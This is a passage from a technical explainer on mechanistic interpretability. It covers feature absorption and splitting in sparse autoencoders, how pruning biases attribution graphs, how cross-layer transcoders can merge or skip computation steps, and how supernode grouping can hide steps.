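| Activations on p | general 1 | general 1 |
| Activations on p + c | general 1, specific 1 | merged 1.41 |
| Summed activation on p + c | 2 | 1.41 |
| Active features on p + c | 2 | 1 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly, so only the sparsity term distinguishes them, and it favours the merged feature. Chanin and colleagues prove that there is no barrier on the way from one solution to the other. Suppose the general feature has activation 1 − δ on p + c and the specific feature writes along c + δp to compensate. With writing directions scaled to length 1, the summed activation is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²). It falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as δ goes from 0 to 1, so every small move towards absorption lowers the loss. (Their own proof leaves the directions unscaled, which gives 2 − δ.)

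The argument doesn't depend on the exact penalty. Ameisen and colleagues train their cross-layer transcoders with a penalty that is nearly proportional to activation for weak features and levels off for strong ones, so it works partly like a sum of activations and partly like a count of active features. In the example, merging would reduce that penalty by 29 to 50 per cent. Top-k dictionaries have no penalty term, but merging frees one of the k places for another feature. The same incentive therefore applies to the transcoders behind attribution graphs, although the measurements below all come from sparse autoencoders and the rates in transcoders may differ.

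To isolate the cause of absorption, Chanin and colleagues trained a small autoencoder on artificial data built from four perpendicular directions. When the directions occurred independently, the autoencoder learned one feature for each. They then changed the data so that one direction occurred only alongside another, and absorption appeared only in that pair.

More realistic data gave partial absorption. A merged feature writes the general direction p and the specific direction c in a fixed ratio, so when the strength of p varied, the general feature fired weakly as a correction. Its activation on p + c was 0.22 when p had strength 1.0, 0.12 at 0.9 and zero at 0.75. In another run, the specific direction occurred without the general one 5 per cent of the time, and the general feature's activation on p + c was 0.67. A general feature can therefore appear in a graph at a fraction of the variable's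 real strength.

The "short" example comes from a sparse autoencoder for layer 3 of Gemma 2 (2B). Chanin and colleagues found a feature in it that detects words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. This feature doesn't fire on "short", even though the model can spell the word. A feature for variants of "short" fires instead. The researchers compared both features with a linear probe, a classifier trained on the model's activations, whose weights give a direction for "starts with S". The "short" feature's writing direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main feature's. But its activation on "short" was about five times as strong as the main feature's when it fires on other words, so it supplied a similar amount of the letter signal.

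Ablation confirmed this. Setting the "short" feature to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than ablating any other feature did. The effect disappeared when the probe direction was removed from the feature's output before the ablation. A researcher who labelled this feature from the examples that activate it would call it "the word 'short'" and miss its role in spelling.

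### How common absorption is

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every sparse autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. They count a case as absorption only if all the main features for the letter are inactive on a token that the probe classifies correctly, and one other feature has by far the largest ablation effect. This criterion misses cases in which several features replace the main ones or the main feature fires weakly, so they expect the true rate to be higher. It also fails after layer 17, because attention has by then copied the letter to the position where the model answers, and ablating features at the word itself has little effect.

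Newer scores avoid that limit by using the probe direction instead of ablation. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, first collects the main features for each letter, including split ones, so that ordinary splitting doesn't count as absorption. It then compares how much these features contribute along the probe direction with how much of that direction the model's activation contains. A fractional version measures how much other features contribute where the main ones fall short, so it also counts partial absorption. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) extends this version from letters to families of concepts.

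*When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores of an ordinary sparse autoencoder on layer 13 of Gemma 2 (2B) with those of designs that organise features by generality. Matryoshka autoencoders train nested dictionaries of different sizes, while the other three designs learn explicit links from general "parent" features to specific "child" features. AG-SAE, the paper's own method, lets a child have several parents.

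| Dictionary | Absorption score (lower is better) | Average active features |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.4 | 50.0 |
| Matryoshka | 12.7 | 50.0 |
| HSAE | 10.2 | 50.0 |
| AG-SAE | 9.2 | 50.1 |
| Tree SAE | 5.1 | 40.8 |

The ordinary dictionary is the most similar to the transcoders that researchers have used for most attribution graphs, which also have no hierarchy. Tree SAE has the lowest score, but with fewer active features. Only 19 per cent of the links it learned passed all three of Shen and colleagues' validation checks, compared with 70 per cent for AG-SAE. Low absorption on letters doesn't guarantee that a dictionary has organised its other concepts sensibly.

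AG-SAE reduces absorption partly by reversing the merger. When a child feature writes some of its parent's direction, the general signal is still in the dictionary but under the wrong feature, and the method moves it back to the parent. In the example above, the merged feature has activation 1.41, and 0.71 of its direction lies along p. Multiplying the two gives the general feature an activation of 1 and leaves c at activation 1, as in the dictionary with separate features. Applying this correction once to a trained autoencoder lowered the absorbed fraction from 42 to 28 per cent, with almost no change in reconstruction or in the number of active features.

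However, a general feature can also fail to fire without absorption. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) confirms that absorption grows with width and sparsity, but also describes very sparse dictionaries in which the closest match to a letter feature fires on only 9 to 70 per cent of the words it should cover. No other feature covers the remaining words. These dictionaries have no feature for the letter, and in an attribution graph the missing signal would come from error nodes.

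### Near-duplicates and context-gated features

Some features write almost the same direction but aren't neat subdivisions of a broader feature. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, looked for such pairs in more than 600 sparse autoencoders from seven families. They called two features redundant if the cosine similarity of their writing directions was at least 0.7. They also ranked features by dominance, which is a feature's average share of the total activation on an input.

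Redundancy was concentrated among the dominant features. In the median autoencoder, features in the top quarter by dominance had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average feature, and this ratio was above 1 in 71.5 per cent of autoencoders. In standard ReLU autoencoders, 26.1 per cent of the ten most dominant features belonged to a redundant pair within the top quarter, compared with 20.5 per cent of the top hundred. Strongly active features are also the most likely to appear in a pruned attribution graph, because an edge's weight is proportional to its source's activation.

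The reading directions were much less alike. Among redundant pairs in the top quarter, they had an average cosine of 0.43, compared with 0.66 for redundant pairs elsewhere. Zhang and Wang explain why training permits this. If two features read the same direction, they fire together, and one feature that writes the sum of their outputs can replace them and reduce the sparsity penalty. But if two features write the same direction and fire on different inputs, only one is active at a time, so the sparsity term doesn't penalise the duplication. Duplicates may even help when training also penalises features that never fire, because they do fire.

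When a dictionary divides a concept, the resulting features can have irrelevant conditions attached. Instead of one feature for colour, a dictionary might have one for "colour and formal text" and another for "colour and informal text", both writing the colour direction. Zhang and Wang call this sharding. On any one prompt, the graph shows only the version whose condition holds, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that formality played a part in the computation.

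Zhang and Wang's worked example comes from an autoencoder with 65,000 features for the small model Pythia-160M. One feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "my" and "their". Their writing directions have a cosine of 0.74 and their reading directions 0.21. In a sample of text, the first feature fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but both fired at the same position only 7 times. Zhang and Wang separately added equal amounts of each writing direction to the model's activations on 18 prompts where neither feature was active. The score for "aim" as the next token rose by an average of 0.56 with one direction and 0.61 with the other, and the two sets of effects had a cosine of 0.94.

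This is good evidence that the two features have nearly the same effect when activated by hand in the same context. It is weaker evidence that the condition is irrelevant, because "the" and "my" are different kinds of word, and the model may use the difference elsewhere. The measured similarity also depends on how one compares effects. Suvorikova and colleagues show that if the output depends linearly on the activation, the similarity of two features' effects over natural text equals the similarity of their activations times the cosine of their effects on the output. If two features almost never fire together, their activation similarity is close to zero, so the similarity of their effects over natural text is also close to zero, even if they have the same effect when activated by hand.

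The 0.7 threshold also includes pairs that aren't exact duplicates. The two "during" features in the splitting example have a cosine of 0.8, though each adds information about its context. The general and merged features in the absorption example have a cosine of 0.71 and never fire together, so they would also count as a redundant pair. Among all pairs with similar writing directions, Zhang and Wang found that 21.5 per cent fire at largely separate positions, and that in another 15.3 per cent one feature fires mostly where the other does. Separate firing alone can't distinguish a gated duplicate from a feature that has absorbed a more general one. With absorption, one of the two features also writes something that the other lacks.

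### Concepts with a continuous range of values

So far each concept has had a single direction. Some concepts, such as temperature or the day of the week, have many values that a model may represent as points along a curve. Suppose the values lie on a circle of radius 1. Since activations can't be negative, a dictionary needs at least three features to cover it. With four features at right angles, a point midway between two of them requires both, with a summed activation of 1.41. More features reduce this cost, because every point then has a closer neighbour:

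| Features on the circle | Largest summed activation, exact reconstruction | Largest squared error with one active feature |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 1.08 | 0.15 |
| 24 | 1.01 | 0.02 |

Each extra feature lowers the loss, but by less than the one before. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports the same pattern in trained autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 features, where covering the circle with more and narrower features lowers the loss slightly. A dictionary may therefore use features for one common concept that it could have used for rarer ones.

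Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found such curves for days, colours, temperatures and ages in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 (8B). When they moved activations gradually along a curve, for instance from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly. A dictionary can represent a curve with a small group of features that all fire for every value, like coordinates, or with many features that each cover a short stretch. Bhalla and colleagues found a mixture, with finer divisions than necessary in some places and several redundant features in others.

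The number of features allowed to be active at once affects how a dictionary divides a concept. In one set of tests on artificial data with known shapes, a compact group of features worked best with about four active features per input. With fewer, unrelated groups of features each covered fragments of a shape, and with more, many redundant features fired for each point.

Neighbouring features on a curve each carry part of one value, so they are not copies of each other. For example, if two features lie at 0 and 45 degrees on the circle, a value of 20 degrees gives the first an activation of 0.60 and the second 0.48. As the value moves towards 45 degrees, the first activation falls and the second rises, so the features fail the test for carrying the same variable. A researcher who left the second feature out of the group would read the value as 0 degrees instead of 20, whereas leaving out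 a split copy would only make the signal look weaker.

One circuit can combine several variables that are each divided among many features. Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks how many characters it has written to decide when to start a new line in text of fixed width. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found that the model represents these counts along curves, with each feature in a family covering one range of a curve. Features for the current position and features for the line width together activate features for the distance left. The graph may contain many nodes for each quantity, but computing the distance left from the other two is still one step.

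### How splitting biases pruning

Splitting a variable among several features doesn't change its total contribution to the output, but pruning ranks each node separately. Suppose four variables feed an output directly: Texas has 40 per cent of the influence, saying a capital 30, Dallas 20 and the question's format 10. (These numbers are invented and leave out the token nodes.) With one feature per variable and the default limit of 80 per cent, pruning keeps only Texas and saying a capital, which total 70 per cent, because adding Dallas would bring the total to 90.

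If the dictionary splits Texas into five features with 8 per cent each, the features for saying a capital, for Dallas and for the format come first and add up to 60 per cent. Two Texas features bring the total to 76 per cent, and a third would push it over the limit.

| Variable | Actual influence | Shown without the split | Shown after the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 40% | 40% | 16% |
| Saying a capital | 30% | 30% | 30% |
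| Dallas | 20% | not shown | 20% |
| Question format | 10% | not shown | 10% |

The most influential variable now looks less important than Dallas, and two variables that pruning had removed now appear, even though the model's computation has not changed.

A variable can also disappear completely. Suppose one variable has 45 per cent of the influence, another has 20, and five minor ones have 7 each. With one feature per variable, the 20 per cent variable ranks second and pruning keeps it. If it splits into four features of 5 per cent each, they rank below all the others, which already total 80 per cent, so pruning removes all four. Since the rule discards little more than a fifth of the total influence, a variable with a much larger share will always keep at least one feature, but a smaller one can lose them all.

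Edge scores shrink even faster. If a source splits into five equal features and its target into four, one edge becomes twenty, each with a twentieth of the original score. The more lenient threshold for edges keeps many of them, which is one reason pruned graphs remain so dense. Lowering the node threshold doesn't correct the bias, because it discards even more of the small pieces. Adding up the influence of similar features before pruning would correct it, but only if the researcher already knows which features belong together.

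### How absorption can hide a real step

Changing the pruning settings can't fix the distortion that absorption causes in the graph, because attribution graphs include only active features and the general feature's activation is zero. Consider again the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Suppose an early feature activates on Dallas and causes a later MLP to write a Texas direction w, along with some further information about Dallas, c. A still later feature that promotes "Austin" reads only w.

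If the dictionary has separate features for w and c, the graph shows Dallas leading to Texas and Texas leading to "Austin". But Dallas nearly always implies Texas, just as "short" implies the letter S, so training can merge the two features. The merged feature has activation 1.41 and writes (w + c)/√2. Its edge to the "Austin" feature is 1.41 × 0.71 = 1, the same as the Texas feature's edge would be. Reconstruction is equally good, so the completeness and replacement scores don't reveal the merge.

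The merged feature fires only on Dallas, so a researcher working from its top examples would label it "Dallas". The graph then appears to show two "Dallas" nodes followed by "Austin". The second node looks redundant, although it introduces Texas, and the model seems to have memorised the answer without working out the state. In Lindsey and colleagues' published graph, the Texas features were active, so this didn't happen there, at least not completely. Even if the graph had lacked a Texas node, that would not have shown that the model skips the step.

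Other prompts can reveal the gap. If questions about Houston and San Antonio activate a Texas feature that feeds the same "Austin" feature, and the question about Dallas doesn't, absorption is a plausible explanation. The dictionary's weights can also provide evidence. In the worked example, the general feature reads along p − c, so its reading direction overlaps negatively with the specific direction that turns it off. Chanin and colleagues suggest that this mismatch between what a feature reads and what it writes could help detect absorption, but caution that it can have other causes.

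## How one concept repeats across layers, and how merging the repeats can erase real steps

Splitting and absorption happen within one layer and come from how dictionaries are trained. Repetition across layers comes partly from the model itself, because MLPs at several depths can write the same variable. A cross-layer transcoder can merge these repeats, but it can also merge steps that the model computes in sequence.

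### Why a model writes the same variable in many layers

One reason a concept repeats across layers is that the residual stream grows. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual Stream Norms Grow Exponentially over the Forward Pass*, measured the length of the stream's vector in the 48-layer GPT2-XL. It increased by about 4.5 per cent per layer between layers 5 and 41, so it was almost five times as long by layer 41. Every attention and MLP block normalises the stream before reading it, which cancels the overall growth. If layer 5 writes a Copenhagen vector and no later layer adds to it, the vector is still there at layer 41, but the blocks read it at about a fifth of its original strength. To keep that strength constant, later layers have to add about 4.5 per cent to the vector per layer, or about 55 per cent every ten layers. A feature that does this both reads and writes Copenhagen, and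 a series of such features is an amplification chain.

The reason the stream grows is less certain. A block receives only the normalised stream, so it can't easily compute the size of an old vector and write its exact negative. It can, however, outweigh the old information by writing new information at a larger scale, an explanation Heimersheim and Turner call a guess. They have better evidence that the growth is built into the weights, since the MLPs in layers 30 to 43 produce larger and larger outputs even for random inputs of a fixed size. In some models from the research group EleutherAI, though, the stream shrinks over part of its depth. Ameisen and colleagues found growth in their 18-layer model, and they report that per-layer graphs contain features that repeat the same function in many layers. If growth causes this repetition, models whose streams grow less should have shorter amplification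 chains.

The second reason is cross-layer superposition, in which several layers jointly compute one feature. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) explain in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* that this is plausible because all layers add to the same stream. Two successive layers are therefore almost parallel branches, except that the later one can also read what the earlier one wrote. A model with more layers than a computation needs can split a single step among several of them. For example, the neurons that recognise Copenhagen might be divided between layers 3 and 4, with neither group using the other's output. Per-layer transcoders would then show two features at different depths that are split copies rather than an amplification chain.

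To look for structure shared across layers, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues trained a crosscoder on an 18-layer model. A crosscoder is a dictionary whose features read and write at many layers at once. Most features were strongest at one layer and faded before and after it, often gradually. The researchers point out that gradual formation fits cross-layer superposition, but would also occur if one layer produced the feature and the next amplified it.

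They also found that a feature's writing direction drifts from layer to layer. The drift is much smaller than expected by chance, but it is substantial even where the feature stays strong. MLPs apparently relay many features along a new direction without otherwise changing them. This is another problem for the test that compares a feature's reading and writing directions, because such a relay could have a low cosine and look like a real step.

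Crosscoders may overstate how many features span several layers. *fmxcoders* (2026) reports that the writing weights of standard crosscoder features spread evenly over the layers, but that only one or two layers, on average, determine whether a feature activates. Constraining the weights and hiding random layers during training roughly doubled the paper's measure of how coherently a feature works across layers. The highest-scoring features mostly detected meaningful concepts, including US states and cities, while low-scoring ones responded to surface properties such as character type. Place names such as Texas and Copenhagen are therefore plausible candidates for variables that many layers share.

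### The Copenhagen chain

Merging can greatly simplify a graph. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues imagine a model that combines two features into a third. The first two features are each present at five successive layers and the third at three, so using a separate dictionary for each layer gives 13 features in total, with many arrows that only show a feature persisting. An ideal crosscoder needs three features and two arrows.

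Ameisen and colleagues found a real case, the Copenhagen path, in a graph with per-layer transcoders for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which their 18-layer model completes with "Denmark". With a cross-layer transcoder, the path collapses into features at layer 1, which write the Copenhagen signal directly to the later layers.

Merging the repeats makes the graph easier to read, and it also removes the intermediate links that a per-layer dictionary might miss. If the dictionary lacks a feature for one of those links, an error node takes its place, and the researcher can't trace the signal back any further.

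However, the merged graph leaves out a chain that the per-layer graph shows. Some of the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other. Going from Copenhagen to Denmark is a step, because the city and the country are different variables. The later Copenhagen features are therefore more than simple repeats, since part of their input comes through the Denmark features.

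Suppose an early feature writes Copenhagen at strength 1.0 and activates a Denmark feature, and a later feature reads Denmark and adds another 0.5 of Copenhagen. The total is 1.5, and suppressing the Denmark feature would reduce it to 1.0. A merged feature that directly writes all 1.5 reconstructs the same total, but its graph predicts that suppressing Denmark would leave Copenhagen unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues don't establish whether the model itself has this loop, but they say that if it does, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful here, meaning that it produces the right activations by a different mechanism.

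They measure the overall effect of merging by average path length, which is the number of arrows between the prompt's tokens and the output, averaged over all paths and weighted by each path's influence. Alongside the two graphs for the Copenhagen prompt, they list averages of 3.7 for per-layer transcoders and 2.3 for the cross-layer transcoder. A path through one feature has two arrows, so these averages correspond to about 2.7 and 1.3 features per path.

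Path length also affects the replacement score, the share of influence that traces back to the prompt's tokens. On the patent prompt, the score was 0.37 with per-layer transcoders and 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder, and path length could account for nearly all of that gap. Completeness was 0.78 and 0.80 respectively, so roughly a fifth of the input to important nodes came from errors in both graphs. If every arrow on a path loses that share, the per-layer graph's 3.7 arrows leave 0.78^3.7, or about 0.40, and the cross-layer graph's 2.3 arrows leave 0.80^2.3, or about 0.60. This is only a rough check, because the path lengths come from a different prompt. Shorter paths can therefore raise the replacement score whether the dictionary removes repeats or leaves out steps.

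Merging makes graphs less redundant. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) argues that it also lets researchers distinguish new features from those carried forward. That depends on the transcoder introducing a feature at the layer where the model computes something new, which the training objective doesn't require. In 2024, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues warned that merged features probably describe a different causal process from the one the model uses.

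### A two-step circuit that becomes one step

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, tested this on a network whose mechanism they knew because they had set its weights by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The network has two MLP layers with a residual stream and no attention. The first layer has four neurons:

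e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, e is 1. For every other combination of a and b, it is 0. The neuron f covers the opposite case, so e + f is 1 exactly when a and b differ, and g + h does the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

| a, b, c, d | Active in the first layer | Sum | i |
|---|---|---|---|
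| 1, −1, −1, 1 | e and h | 2 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | e | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | none | 0 | 0 |

Each of the nine quantities has its own direction in the residual stream, so this is a sequence of distinct steps. The second neuron reads only the first layer's results and writes a new variable.

Lange and colleagues recorded the inputs and outputs of both layers for all 16 possible inputs and trained a cross-layer transcoder on this data, with 32 features per layer. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the transcoder reconstructed both outputs perfectly without activating any second-layer features. First-layer features produced the second layer's output through their additional decoders.

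Eight first-layer features compute everything, as a lookup table. Four of them each recognise one of the four inputs for which the whole expression is true, and write the correct intermediate values and the final answer together. The other four detect cases in which one of the XORs is false and cancel the corresponding intermediate values. A single ReLU is enough to recognise one input. For example, ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) is 1 for the first row of the table above and 0 for the other 15 inputs.

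An attribution graph based on this transcoder would show arrows from the inputs to a first-layer feature and from that feature to the answer. It would have no arrow from the XOR results to the answer, although the network can't produce the answer without them. A researcher would probably conclude that the two layers share one computation, as in cross-layer superposition. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same data recovered the actual circuit. Their second-layer features took input only from e, f, g and h, and fired only when the expression was true.

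### Why training rewards the shortcut

The sparsity penalty favors the shortcut because it penalizes one feature that writes to several layers less than separate features that each write to one. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, a feature's penalty depends on its activation times the length of the vector formed by concatenating all its decoder vectors. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of N layers, the concatenated vector has length √(1² + 1² + … + 1²) = √N. With a separate feature for each layer, the lengths would add up to N.

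| Layers written to | One feature (√N) | Separate features (N) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 4 |
| 9 | 3.00 | 9 |
| 16 | 4.00 | 16 |

In the Boolean network, a first-layer feature has to be active anyway to reconstruct the first layer's output. Giving it a second decoder for the final answer adds 0.41 to its length, while activating a second-layer feature would add 1. The penalty is the tanh of activation times length, so it levels off and the second decoder adds even less. The penalty is tanh(1) = 0.76 with one decoder and tanh(1.41) = 0.89 with two. The second decoder adds only 0.13, about a sixth of the penalty for a new feature. Top-k dictionaries have no penalty term, so they don't penalize extra decoders at all.

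The same incentive makes a cross-layer transcoder merge the Copenhagen features, as its designers intended. The loss has no term to distinguish a variable that persists from one that a later layer recomputes.

The shortcut is limited because a lookup table needs a feature for every case. A version of the Boolean network that checks whether all n pairs differ needs 2n + 1 neurons and still only two layers, but a lookup table needs 2ⁿ features for the true cases alone. For two pairs, that is 5 neurons against 4 features, and for twenty pairs, 41 against about a million. Shortcuts should therefore be most common where a dictionary can list the cases. A list of well-known cities and their states would fit easily into a dictionary with millions of features, so shortcuts are more likely in two-step factual recall than in a computation with many independent inputs.

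An obvious remedy is to add up the decoder lengths separately, so that the penalty for writing to N layers is N. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues used this sum in their crosscoders, but noted that the joined length gives a better balance between accuracy and the total number of active features. Lange and colleagues consider the sum the most promising fix but haven't tested it systematically. In an informal trial on a Qwen 3 model, another researcher saw little change in how active features were distributed over the layers. This may be partly because the penalty levels off. If tanh applies to the summed length, a second decoder raises the penalty from 0.76 to tanh(2) = 0.96, still a much smaller increase than the 0.76 a new feature would add.

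Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, say five. This would prevent long jumps and reduce the compute needed for training, but features that persist across more layers than that would still have some duplicates. It also wouldn't prevent shortcuts between neighbouring layers, like the one in the Boolean example.

### Do cross-layer transcoders shift work to early layers?

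If this incentive matters in language models, cross-layer transcoders should rely more on early features than per-layer transcoders do. Lange and colleagues trained both types on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and an average of about 12 to 15 active per layer. In the cross-layer transcoder, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The per-layer transcoders, trained jointly in the same way, had similar numbers in every layer, so differences in the layers' activations don't explain the imbalance.

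They then used public transcoders for Gemma 2 (2B) to build attribution graphs for several dozen prompts. For each graph, they added up the positive arrows from features, layer by layer. The total rose steadily with depth for per-layer transcoders, but nearly all of it came from the first two layers for the cross-layer transcoder.

Both results fit the theory, but they would also fit a transcoder that works as intended. Merging places a feature that persists from layer 1 to layer 17 at layer 1, as in the Copenhagen graph, so removing genuine repeats also moves activity towards the start. The shift is large, but the results don't show how much of it comes from lost steps. On a passage from the MIT software licence, the two types of transcoder suggested different mechanisms, but without a known circuit Lange and colleagues can't say which was right. They acknowledge that the per-layer transcoders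 may have added intermediate structure that isn't in the model. They also studied only MLPs, and a toy network with 16 inputs is unusually easy to replace with a table.

Later work suggests that the concentration in the first layers isn't universal. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained cross-layer transcoders on the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B. Their method allows 360 active features per token across all layers and learns during training how to divide them. The number per layer peaked at 14.4 in layer 16, in the middle of the model, and fell to 0.9 in the last layer.

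To find out how many features each layer needed, Zhuo and colleagues also trained a version with exactly ten active features in every layer. Its reconstruction error was highest in the middle layers. From layer 5 to layer 27, the number of features each layer received under the flexible method closely tracked this error (correlation 0.85). But the first few layers received more than their low error would predict, including 13.8 in layer 3. The last layers received very few, although they weren't especially easy to reconstruct, because earlier features supplied part of their output. Zhuo and colleagues attribute both deviations to the fact that training does little to discourage extra decoders. So this larger model also has the early-layer bias, but its middle layers draw features too because they are harder to reconstruct.

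Their selection rule may add to the bias because it ranks features by activation times the length of the joined decoder vectors. At equal activation, a first-layer feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of the 36 layers scores six times as high as a last-layer feature that writes a vector of length 1 to its only layer.

The flexible method also had a higher replacement score than the version with ten features per layer (0.617 against 0.577), although it reconstructed the last nine layers less accurately. The average unexplained variance was similar, at 27.1 per cent against 27.6. Fixing the number of features per layer therefore reduces accuracy only slightly and prevents a layer from ending up with almost no features, but it doesn't ensure that those features represent what the layer computes.

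### Does a shortcut matter if it predicts every input?

Some readers of Lange and colleagues' work questioned whether the toy transcoder's error matters. A single layer can compute the Boolean function, and the transcoder gives the right answer every time. One critic argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on values other than +1 and −1.

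For the simplest version of the lookup table, the test is easy to do by hand. Take the feature ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) and its three counterparts for the other true cases, and add their outputs. The total matches i on all 16 original inputs. Now set a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1. In the network, e is 2 and the other three neurons are 0, so i is 1. All four lookup features are 0, so the table's answer is 0. (The trained transcoder's weights may differ from this version, so it could fail on other inputs.)

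Lange and colleagues replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions. Two programs can multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication, but a description of how the first works would be wrong for the second.

The difference also matters on familiar inputs, because researchers use graphs to predict what happens when they change something inside a model. With the input 1, −1, −1, 1, both e and h are 1 and the answer is 1. If a researcher sets e to zero, the sum falls to 1 and the network's answer becomes 0. The transcoder's graph has no arrow from e to the answer, so it wrongly predicts that the answer will stay at 1, even if the shortcut gives the right answer for every input.

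Another reader suggested that the licence example shows only that one transcoder missed one feature. The decoder-cost argument gives a reason to expect such omissions regularly, but how often they occur in language models is still unknown.

Per-layer transcoders can also learn mechanisms that the model lacks. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained a transcoder on a layer that computes the absolute value of each input separately. With varied data, the transcoder learned the correct solution, with one feature for positive values of each input and one for negative values. When a single data point made up 5 per cent of the training data, the transcoder added a feature that responded to that point's full combination of inputs and produced its complete output. The layer had no such mechanism, but the extra feature let the transcoder handle a frequent case with fewer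 active features.

Olah argues that training one layer at a time limits how far a transcoder can diverge from the model, because it has to match the model after every step. By analogy, two sorting programs whose memory must match after every operation are probably the same program. A cross-layer transcoder also has to match every layer's output, but it can use features from earlier layers to do it. In the Boolean network, it matched both outputs exactly but left out the second step.

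General tests of faithfulness don't clearly favour either cross-layer or per-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the replacement models and the original model, and the directions of the effects agreed about equally well for both types. Per-layer transcoders had the smaller error one layer after the change, but in the largest dictionaries their errors then accumulated slightly faster. These results are averages over many changes, so they could miss a few skipped steps that matter for a particular prompt.

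You therefore can't tell how many steps a model took from the length of a path. Seven Copenhagen features in a row can carry a single variable, and a computation that needs two layers can appear as a path through one feature.

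## Grouping similar features into supernodes

Researchers usually group similar nodes into supernodes, draw arrows between them, and count steps on this simplified diagram rather than on the raw graph. In the best-known example, the Dallas, Texas and "Austin" stages are all supernodes. The number of steps therefore depends on which nodes the researcher grouped together, and on whether the nodes in each group really represent the same variable.

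### What a supernode asserts

Grouping features into a supernode amounts to claiming that they play the same role on one prompt. For example, Ameisen and colleagues treat the three "Digital" features in the acronym prompt as a unit. This group does correspond to one variable, because the three features are split copies of one feature on that prompt.

Researchers group features on different grounds depending on the claim they want to make. Ameisen and colleagues may group features that fire in similar contexts, have similar effects on the output, or have similar incoming or outgoing edges. They generally also want the grouped features to promote each other and to affect later nodes with the same sign. Features in one layer can't promote each other, so this preference fits amplification chains best. But it also fits a sequence of steps, such as when a Dallas feature promotes a Texas feature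 and both push towards "Austin".

Ameisen and colleagues group features because a single feature often accounts for only part of a component of the mechanism, and because dictionaries tend to divide concepts more finely than the explanation requires. The groups vary in size. In the acronym graph, the supernode for saying a word that starts with D has six features, while the one for putting an A in second place has one.

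They say that grouping by hand is laborious and somewhat subjective, and that it probably loses information. It also makes a mechanism hard to follow across prompts, because different members of a group are active on different prompts. They tried clustering features automatically by their writing directions and by the graph's edges, but no automated method covered all the groupings they needed. They did not measure how coherent their own groups were and left that for readers to judge.

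Some of the manual groups contain more than one variable. The Michael Jordan supernode includes features that respond to "Michael", a layer-1 feature that responds to the full name "Michael Jordan", and features for other celebrities. The first name would fit Michael Jackson equally well, so the full-name feature adds information. Grouping these features hardly matters in a diagram of how the model gets from Jordan to basketball, but it would matter to someone counting the steps the model takes to identify Jordan. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the problem is common. After studying addition, where they could check exactly what each feature does, they came to think that labels such as "unknown entity" combine features at different depths with specialised roles.

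### Calculating the arrows between supernodes

Once the groups are fixed, the edge from a source supernode S to a target supernode T is a weighted average over the target's members:

edge(S→T) = Σₜ [ext(t) × Σₛ A′(s→t)] / Σₜ ext(t)

The sums run over the nodes t in T and s in S. A′(s→t) is the edge from s to t, normalised so that each node's incoming edges sum to one. The weight ext(t), which Ameisen and colleagues call frac_external, is the share of t's input that comes from outside its own supernode.

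Take a source group with two nodes, s₁ and s₂, and a target group with two nodes, t₁ and t₂, where t₁ feeds t₂. (The numbers are invented.)

| Target node | From s₁ | From s₂ | From t₁ | From other nodes | ext |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| t₂ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The source group supplies 0.6 of t₁'s input and 0.3 of t₂'s, so the edge is (1.0 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) / 1.4 = 0.51. The same calculation gives 0.31 for the other nodes. These add up to 0.83 instead of 1, and the missing 0.17 comes from the edge from t₁ to t₂. This is the largest single edge in the table, but the diagram leaves it out because it starts and ends inside one box.

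Grouping t₁ and t₂ removes only a repetition from the diagram if both are Copenhagen features, but it removes the step from Dallas to Texas if t₁ represents Dallas and t₂ represents Texas. The loss of a step is especially hard to see when t₂ depends entirely on t₁, because ext(t₂) is then zero and the weighting gives t₂ no influence on the size of the arrows into the group.

### Grouping by sources and effects

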